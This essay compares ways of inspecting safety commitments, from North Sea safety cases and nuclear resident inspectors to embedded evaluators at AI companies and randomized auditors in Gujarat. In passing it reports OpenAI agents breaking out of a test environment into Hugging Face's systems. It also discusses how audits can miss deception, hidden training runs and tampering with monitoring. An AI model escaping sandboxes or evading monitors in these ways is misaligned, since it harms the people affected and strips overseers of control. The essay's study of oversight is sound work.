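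Regulations made in 1992 turned this method into law. An operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and reduce the risks to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". Under this British legal test, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The operator also had to show that its management system could ensure compliance with the law. HSE had to accept the safety case before the platform could operate, and the operator could be prosecuted for not following the procedures in it. Inspectors could therefore hold a company to specific promises it had written for its own platform.

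The Health and Safety Executive surveyed the industry soon afterwards for *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Managers at 21 companies generally supported the idea of safety cases, and nine of the companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Many managers complained about paperwork, and one objected to writing separate safety cases for installations of identical design. Companies often gave only the numerical risk assessment to outside contractors, so staff on the platform could have little to do with calculating their own risks. The evaluation also reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, but this came from figures in a limited number of the safety cases and so depended on the operators' own analysis.

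In 2005 HSE reduced the paperwork by replacing resubmission every three years with a thorough review every five. Meanwhile, its inspectors had grown concerned about the condition of ageing platforms and began a programme covering about 100 installations. Paterson describes their 2007 findings as deeply troubling. Maintenance standards varied widely, even between platforms run by the same company, and some operators struggled to track which equipment was defective or overdue for repair. The condition of pipes and valves was declining. A good checklist could have caught many of these faults. HSE still had to inspect the equipment itself, even after accepting an operator's argument about how it would maintain its platform.

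### One sentence, five controls

AI companies write most of their safety commitments in general terms, so a reviewer has to make them more specific before checking them. Homewood and colleagues quote the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since rewritten. It said Anthropic "may also solicit external expert input prior to making final decisions" on its assessments of a model's capabilities and safeguards.

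No reviewer could find a breach of this sentence, because "may" permits the company to do nothing. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such options with if-then commitments that state what triggers the consultation. One version could read, "If a model scores above 60% on our test of dangerous biological knowledge, two outside experts must comment in writing before the chief executive approves its release." A reviewer could then check the model's score and whether both experts commented before the release was approved. The score and the number of experts are invented for illustration.

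The company can then split the new sentence into controls. In auditing, a control is a specific step that has an owner and a record, and an auditor can test whether it was performed.

| Control | Trigger | Owner | Deadline | Record | Reviewer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the score | The model finishes the test | Evaluation lead | One working day | Score, date and model version | Recalculate a sample of scores from the raw answers |
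| Engage two experts | A score above 60% | Head of safety | Five working days | Contracts and declarations of interest | Contact the experts |
| Send them the assessment | Signed contracts | Author of the assessment | Ten working days before the decision | A copy of the documents sent | Compare it with the chief executive's copy |
| Answer their comments | Comments arrive | Author of the assessment | Before the decision | A written reply to each comment | Trace a sample of comments to the replies |
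| Hold the release | Someone requests release | Release manager | Until the other steps are complete | An approval with the date and time | Compare it with the other records, and try to release a dummy model without approval |

If the chief executive approves the release on Tuesday and the experts' comments arrive on Thursday, anyone can see that the company has broken its commitment, even without knowing much about biology.

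The controls still leave room for evasion. A team could run the test several times and log only one that scored 59%, so the reviewer would need a record of every attempt. The head of safety could choose two experts who rarely disagree with the company. Even an accurately reported score of 59% triggers no action, though the difference between 59% and 61% may be chance. Further controls could close each gap, but they would require more records and leave staff less freedom to respond to something unexpected.

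Some words can't be turned into a requirement that a reviewer can check without losing part of their meaning. Suppose a framework requires new tests after a "significant" increase in a model's capabilities. The company could define "significant" as a fourfold increase in the computing power used for training. A reviewer could check that figure, but the company would not have to retest a model that became much more capable through better training methods.

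A promise of "adequate" safeguards is even harder to inspect, because adequacy depends on who attacks them. The company might promise that a hired team will spend 200 hours trying to defeat the safeguards. If the team fails, the reviewer knows only that these people failed in that time. The company could instead name a committee and require it to record why it considers the safeguards adequate. That makes the decision easier to trace, but someone must still judge whether the committee's reasons are good.

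Environmental regulators have had similar trouble with "appropriate". Coglianese and Lazer point out that neither the firm nor the inspector may know what an appropriate procedure for reducing toxic chemicals is, and that an inspector who has grown too close to a firm can use the ambiguity in the firm's favour. The federal rule on chemical accidents instead lists eight subjects that operating instructions must cover, including emergency shutdown and restarting afterwards. An inspector can confirm that all eight are covered without knowing whether the instructions would work. Some agencies keep the binding rule general and publish detailed guidance that firms are free to ignore, though firms may come to treat it as binding anyway.

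### How much translation a reviewer needs

A reviewer can grade each commitment as the company wrote it, for instance as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant, without translating the framework first. This is the first of three approaches that Homewood and colleagues compare. It requires few resources, and outsiders can easily match the grades to the published text. But two reviewers may read the same sentence differently, and some commitments, such as Anthropic's sentence about expert input, would pass whatever the company did. A company that fails also learns little about what to fix.

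Under a control framework, the company lists the outcomes that each commitment requires, then sets up controls to achieve them and puts those controls into practice before the review. The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls. Accountants and technology companies already work this way, so there are standards and trained people to draw on. The approach costs more, and controls that are too rigid may make it harder for the company to respond to a new risk.

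Homewood and colleagues illustrate the method with the objective of keeping a safety case accurate after the company releases a model. Their five sample controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The controls are sensible, and the reviewer marks each one yes or no. A company could still pass all five with an inaccurate safety case, because none of them tests its accuracy.

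The remaining approach is a process maturity framework, which grades how well a company carries out a process on a scale from one to five. The example here is forecasting when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level one, the company makes few forecasts or none. At level three, it forecasts consistently and managers use the results when deciding how to prepare. At level five, its forecasts match those of the best human forecasters, and the reviewer can recalculate their accuracy. One measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is one if the event happened and zero if not. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and lower scores are better.

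A maturity scale can distinguish a company that does something badly from one that does it well, which a yes-or-no control often cannot. It also takes a lot of resources to build, and reviewers rarely use such scales to judge compliance. A company may work on moving up a level when a single repair would do more for safety. None of the packages Homewood and colleagues suggest includes a maturity framework. In the least demanding package, reviewers judge compliance against the commitment as written, and in the more demanding ones they use a light or a comprehensive set of controls.

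Controls seem the best choice for a duty that arises on a definite occasion, such as consulting experts before a release. They work less well where the quality of the work matters most, as in forecasting. Grading the framework as written is mainly useful for finding commitments that no company could break.

### Does checking change what it checks?

Once people know what an inspector will look at, they may change their work to suit the inspection. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, developed this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors need evidence they can work with, so organisations change their activities to produce it. Many auditors examine the organisation's own system for controlling the work rather than the work itself. Power thought this could reassure outsiders without telling them much about the quality of the work.

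Reviewing AI testing through logs could change which tests are run. A researcher who suspects that a model is dangerous might learn most by improvising questions for an afternoon and following up whatever looks strange, while a standard test produces a score that is easy to log. If reviewers ask only for the log, managers have reason to pay for more standard tests and less improvised questioning, even though nobody has decided that standard tests are better.

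Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which auditors test a system themselves, from indirect verification, in which they check evidence of tests the company ran. They favour indirect verification, the kind of audit that worried Power, partly because auditors who run the tests may be less impartial when judging their own work. They acknowledge that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. To address Power's concern, they require publication of the criteria and at least some of the results, so that readers can judge the audit. Publication would expose weak criteria, but readers would still not know what the auditors had failed to look for.

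Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how organisations influence the rules they are supposed to follow. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not say exactly how employers had to comply. Employers wrote policies and set up complaint procedures, which their lawyers and personnel managers promoted as the mark of a law-abiding employer. Courts gradually began to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such policies and procedures.

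Woolfson argued in *Times Higher Education* that North Sea oil companies dismissed specific targets as "old-fashioned" and used the language of "goal-setting" to keep wide discretion. HSE's survey gives this some support, since the most common worry managers expressed about the new regime was a return to prescriptive rules. But the managers may also have sincerely believed, as Cullen did, that detailed rules had failed.

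Frontier AI developers are well placed to exert the influence Edelman described, because they wrote the first safety frameworks and legislators then borrowed the idea. If courts or regulators come to treat the existence of a framework as proof of reasonable care, the companies will have defined their own duty. This could happen without bad faith, because regulators often have to learn what is practical from the people who do the work.

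Judgement-based review is one response to both problems. The reviewer can ask about anything that bears on the risk, including work that leaves no neat record, and can refuse to accept the existence of a committee or policy as proof that it works. Paterson defends this approach for the North Sea, arguing that no regulator could write detailed safety rules for an industry this complex, and that looking for what operators fail to see is much more straightforward.

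He is probably right about the rules, but looking for what operators miss is also difficult. The meat inspectors who could not evaluate the plans in front of them had this kind of task. A reviewer also needs enough confidence to reject a polished argument, and safety cases can become paperwork written to support a conclusion already reached, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. Reviewers who are free to look beyond the paperwork may not do so. The judges in Edelman's study, whose job is to exercise judgement, still deferred to employers' procedures.

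The British offshore regime combined judgement with fixed requirements. The Health and Safety Executive judged each operator's argument, and the operator then had to follow the procedures it had promised. A reviewer of an AI company could work in the same way. The controls would show whether two experts commented before the chief executive approved a release, and the reviewer would read their comments and decide whether approving the release was a reasonable response.

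## What the inspector is allowed to see

A reviewer who compares a release approval with two experts' comments sees only the documents the company provides. If the company chooses which approvals the reviewer sees, finding no problems shows only that those approvals were in order.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids much of this dependence by keeping its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. It began posting these resident inspectors in 1978 and has usually had at least two at each site. They work there full time, in an office that the plant's owner must provide rent-free and make private enough for confidential conversations. Federal regulations require the owner to give inspectors who have passed the plant's identity, security and radiation checks "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not tell colleagues that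 an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

A resident inspector can walk into the control room at three in the morning, watch one shift hand over to the next, or follow a technician through a pump test. Inspectors read the operators' logs, the maintenance records and the condition reports in which staff write down anything that looks wrong. They also attend daily planning meetings. If a manager says at a meeting that a pump is fixed, the inspector can read the work order, ask the technician and look at the pump. But two inspectors cannot watch several hundred employees around the clock, so they check only a sample of the work.

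### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers making repairs at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. While the reactor was running, only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick had held back cooling water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which the lining was not designed to do.

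The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The water had leaked through cracks in a tube that passes through the reactor vessel head, and the acid had been corroding the steel for several years. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant during those years.

The resident inspectors could not easily look at the reactor head. It sits under insulation in a highly radioactive area, and people can examine it only when the reactor is shut down, usually for refuelling. But the leak left traces elsewhere. Boric acid repeatedly fouled the air coolers in the building around the reactor. Rust-coloured particles clogged the filters on radiation monitors so quickly that staff sometimes changed them every other day. During a refuelling shutdown in April 2000, staff photographed rusty deposits streaming from openings around the head and attached the picture to a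 condition report. The residents knew about the coolers and filters and could read condition reports, but nobody at the NRC connected these signs.

An NRC task force concluded in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. The NRC, the plant's operator and the wider industry had all failed to follow up what they knew from leaks at other plants, and the NRC had not combined the information it already had about this one. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, similarly found in 2004 that the NRC's inspections and assessments had produced inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. The NRC had also considered the operator a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions.

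The inspectors needed to know what the deposits meant. Many engineers believed that boric acid would dry out on the hot head and do little damage, so a rusty filter looked like a maintenance nuisance. In autumn 2001, while NRC officials were deciding whether to order an early shutdown to look for cracks, the operator also misled them by overstating in letters how thoroughly its staff had examined the head. The operator later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC.

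More rights of entry would probably not have helped at Davis-Besse, since the resident inspectors already had about as much access as any regulator gives. They found out much less than their access allowed. But an inspector without that access would have had even less chance of noticing the coolers and filters, and would have had to rely on the letters.

### Checking a site without learning its secrets

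The owner of a site may have good reasons to keep some things from an inspector. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. The site might be a military laboratory or a factory with a secret manufacturing process, so the inspected country may limit what the inspectors see there, under a procedure called managed access.

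The country can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also insist that inspectors analyse samples only for chemicals relevant to the treaty. The inspectors can do this by loading their instrument with a library of only those chemicals and their breakdown products. The instrument will then identify traces of a nerve agent but not the factory's own compounds.

In return, the country must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it has covered up is unrelated to the suspected breach. If it hides the shape of a reaction vessel under a sheet, for instance, it might let the inspectors take a sample from the drain underneath. The inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, so other members can take any refusals into account.

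A country may also let the inspectors enter only some of the buildings, provided the inspectors choose which ones. Suppose a site has 100 buildings and one contains evidence of a weapon. Inspectors who pick 20 at random have a 20% chance of entering it. If five buildings contain evidence, they have about a 68% chance of entering at least one. If the site's managers pick the 20, the inspectors will probably find nothing in either case.

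There is little evidence on how well this works. Britain practised challenge inspections at its own sensitive sites before the treaty was signed, but by 2025 no member had ever requested a real one. The inspected country must let inspectors inside the final perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. Chemical residues may survive that long, and the inspectors can watch what leaves the site in the meantime. An AI company could delete files in minutes, so a similar delay would be much more damaging unless someone had secured copies of the records beforehand.

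Brundage and colleagues propose comparable methods for AI audits. Auditors could work on the company's premises or use devices that the company monitors. One auditor could read a sensitive document under a strict confidentiality agreement and not show it to the rest of the team. Where no outsider may read the material, an AI system could summarise it. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a company that sees them in advance could train its model to pass them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try a method that protects both sides, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

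If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as auditing standards already allow in other fields. A company with something to hide would then gain less by refusing. The company and the auditor may still disagree about whether a justification is adequate, so the proposal also needs someone to settle disputes quickly.

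### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which tie the confidence a reader should have in an audit to how much time and access the auditors had. Each level includes the access of the levels below it. At the lowest level, auditors have black-box access, so they can send the model inputs and read its outputs, usually through an application programming interface (API). At the third level, they have white-box access, which also lets them examine the model's weights and internal workings.

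| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, and a few internal documents | Run their own tests and interview key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
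| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | Repeat some company tests, attack the safeguards, and check that the audited model is the one in use | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
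| 3: high | Several years | Every model in full, training data, safety-related messages, and any system or decision | Monitor continuously and review major decisions as managers make them | Most concealment and major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware and short-notice site visits | Use several independent teams, test chips for tampering and attack the verification tools | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

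A level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but this would not show whether the company kept its promises. A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and might conclude that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. A compliance review of the kind Homewood and colleagues describe therefore becomes possible at roughly level 2.

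Even at level 2, the auditors assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. At level 3, they can look into anything but still rely on monitoring equipment that a determined company might compromise. Level 4 is for situations where neither side trusts the other, such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that companies could already manage level 1, and that level 2 would be ready in the first half of the year if they invested in ways to protect their secrets. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible with existing technology. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with substantial investment. One obstacle is that auditors can't rule out a hidden training run without a trustworthy record of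 what the company's chips have been doing, and the tools for producing that record are immature.

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that a level 1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems and would benefit if companies adopted the scheme. But the main argument does not depend on who makes it, since an auditor who has seen only one system cannot vouch for the others.

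### When a correct finding misleads

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give readers the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen.

An audit can be accurate but misleading if it covers only a developer's best-behaved system. A developer may have a public chatbot, unfinished research models, special versions for large customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any product. An audit of the chatbot alone could miss the system most likely to cause harm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran in the public ChatGPT setup. A tester with access only to that setup could easily have missed behaviour that was much more common inside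 the company.

Brundage and colleagues describe another error, which they call configuration drift. Suppose auditors test an assistant in March, when it can only answer questions, and in April the company lets it send emails and run programs. The company could truthfully say that auditors had examined the underlying model, which hasn't changed, but they never examined what the assistant can now do. Filters, instructions and the rules for choosing which model answers a question can also change without notice. Auditors therefore need to report which configuration they tested and which changes would make their findings out of date.

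Safe parts can also make up an unsafe whole. A model may refuse to write a program for breaking into a computer network, yet answer ten harmless-looking questions whose answers add up to the same program. An agent that can use several tools might put the pieces together without any single step looking dangerous. Lord Cullen saw the same problem in rules that dealt with each part of an oil platform separately. Conversely, strong safeguards elsewhere in the system can make a worrying model reasonably safe.

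A similar mistake is to check a product's security and assume that the company is equally secure. A company may require customers to use strong passwords while keeping the model's weights on a poorly protected research server, where a thief could copy them.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This will cost more and require more kinds of expertise than a narrow audit. A narrow audit can still be worth having if the auditors state its limits clearly and readers pay attention to them.

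Much outside testing of frontier models has been narrow. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR's testers API access to the final model and to a version it called "railfree", and let them read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also updated its answers to some of METR's questions about its safety practices. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Anthropic had less control over METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the text, but METR approved the final version.

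Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late for some of the most serious risks. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Much of the danger also depends on company procedures that an outside tester cannot observe, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model. The paper's main example is an incident at OpenAI two months before publication, which arose well before outsiders normally test a model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

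### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity exercise left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators at first had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could examine records of what the agents had done and written, but there was far too much to read. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them. At two minutes per record, they could read 4,320 records, with no time left for interviews or checking.

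The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. People can catch some of these errors by checking a sample of the results against the original records. Omissions are harder to catch that way, because the investigator has to find the missing detail in material that nobody has read.

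Investigators looking into an accident have some advantages over routine inspectors, because they know roughly what happened and when, and the company is under pressure to explain it. According to Tom's Guide, METR proposes that investigators read the transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Each source can help fill gaps in the others. For example, a transcript may show an agent doing something forbidden, and an engineer can explain which alarm should have gone off.

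Investigators who arrive after an incident can study only what the company recorded and kept. They also start from an incident that someone noticed. They could not learn from six days on one incident how many smaller ones had gone unnoticed, or whether OpenAI normally followed its safety procedures. For that, they would have needed to be there before anything went wrong, or to have access to a broad sample of ordinary work.

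### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with the "employee-like access" that was disputed in November. NRC resident inspectors have had similar access for decades, but under federal regulations that a plant's owner cannot renegotiate.

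Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the access as "comparable to an employee's". Evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic says this access lets them report incidents and verify whether it is keeping its safety commitments. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly.

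These terms are broad and explicitly cover compliance. But Anthropic also wrote that many details were still being worked out, and that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. "Comparable to an employee's" could mean many things, since a new engineer and a head of security see very different parts of a company. Until the evaluators publish what they asked for and what they received, outsiders must rely mainly on Anthropic's own description.

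OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, known as checkpoints. What each organisation receives depends on its task. The terms below come from the announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, some as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

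| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Agreed models, periods and questions, and interviews only with approved employees |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training and help correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
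| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, records and monitoring data from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers that one run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | No publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

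METR's assessment covers reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and design experiments. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment and had asked to analyse internal incidents like the one involving Hugging Face.

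The agreed scope limits what each assessor can conclude. One claim Apollo will examine is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Finding an attempt would disprove the claim, but if Apollo finds none, it can vouch only for the models and periods it examined. Readers will need to know how much of OpenAI's internal use those periods cover and who proposed them, because finding no attempts is stronger evidence if Apollo chose the periods itself.

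Mowshowitz says that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is largely true of the first phase, which mostly covers how models behave and how well OpenAI's tests and monitors work. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include how test results affect decisions to release a model. That assessment would come much closer to a compliance review, although its terms are not final.

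OpenAI also controls much of the assessors' contact with its staff. It selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Any worker can visit an NRC inspector in a private office, but an OpenAI employee with doubts about a safety test could discuss them with Apollo only if OpenAI had selected the employee for an interview or was involved first.

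Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could confirm this from the system's logs if it has access to them. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not publish what the engineer had said. The rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report.

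The lack of access to internal messages matters because employees may discuss problems on Slack before anyone writes a formal report. Access to these messages would help assessors find out what to ask about, though it would not guarantee that they notice a problem. At Davis-Besse, the important clues were in the plant's own records, and the inspectors missed their significance. Some messages will contain personal information or trade secrets, but OpenAI could, for example, let assessors choose search terms or a random sample of channels and then remove unrelated confidential material.

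Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Readers might then learn that Apollo found a serious weakness but be unable to judge the evidence. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for weaknesses that attackers could exploit, provided the delay has a limit.

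Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because the public has no other way to test them. But the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors could learn about problems that the public cannot. Transluce can also raise disagreements with the committee.

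OpenAI disputes that it is offering little. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company also replied that standards do not exist yet and that access may widen, and it pointed to a procedure for providing statements about things assessors learn informally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

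Judging by the published terms, the critics are right that this is not employee-like access, but it is more than OpenAI gave METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. Apollo's access to training data, code and checkpoints goes beyond level 1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, although its questions are much narrower than those a level 2 audit of the company would require. The pilots are also limited in length, whereas *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

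Outsiders will soon have better evidence about how OpenAI uses its discretion. Transluce plans to start work in early December and has said it will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

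## Who appoints and pays the inspector

An auditor with full access may still leave a bad finding out of the report if the audited firm can hire someone else next year. In most markets for third-party audits, the firm chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The regulators, customers and neighbours who rely on the report have no say in either.

Governments often respond by certifying auditors and threatening to withdraw the certificate from anyone who files a false report. An auditor might earn $20,000 a year from each of 15 factories, or $300,000 in total. If an honest report on one factory would lose that client, the auditor loses $20,000 a year by being honest. A false report would lose the auditor all $300,000, but only if someone detects it. The auditor is therefore better off financially being honest only if the chance of detection is above one in fifteen, or about 7%. If a reputation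 for strictness would drive away three clients, the chance has to be above 20%. Certification shows that an auditor knows how to measure correctly, but if nobody repeats the measurements, the chance of detection may be close to zero.

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had plenty of qualified staff. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing Enron's accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than the audit. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a very important client for the Houston office that did the work.

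### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how often auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat slanted their reports, which a scandal like Enron's doesn't show, and tested a way to prevent it.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. The High Court created the scheme with several safeguards. Each audit team needed members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

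Nobody involved thought the scheme worked. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a token review.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

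- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

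Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

The limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

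The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest or better-qualified auditors. But the improvement was incomplete, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

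The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the average effect depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to about 0.11 standard deviations.

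The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Plants slightly over the limit probably made few cuts because they had little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

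### Why the package came as one

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all of them, so the experiment can't show how much each rule contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the rules separately, and they argue that some would do little alone. An auditor who received a higher fee without any checks could keep the extra money without doing better work. Repeat measurements would give only a weak incentive if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee didn't cover the laboratory work.

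Evidence about the individual parts of the new rules is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under these rules rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but the researchers also reassigned plants among auditors at about that time. Under the old rules, auditors also became more accurate if the colleges had recently repeated their readings, perhaps because they realised that someone might check again.

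Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment as its normal practice.

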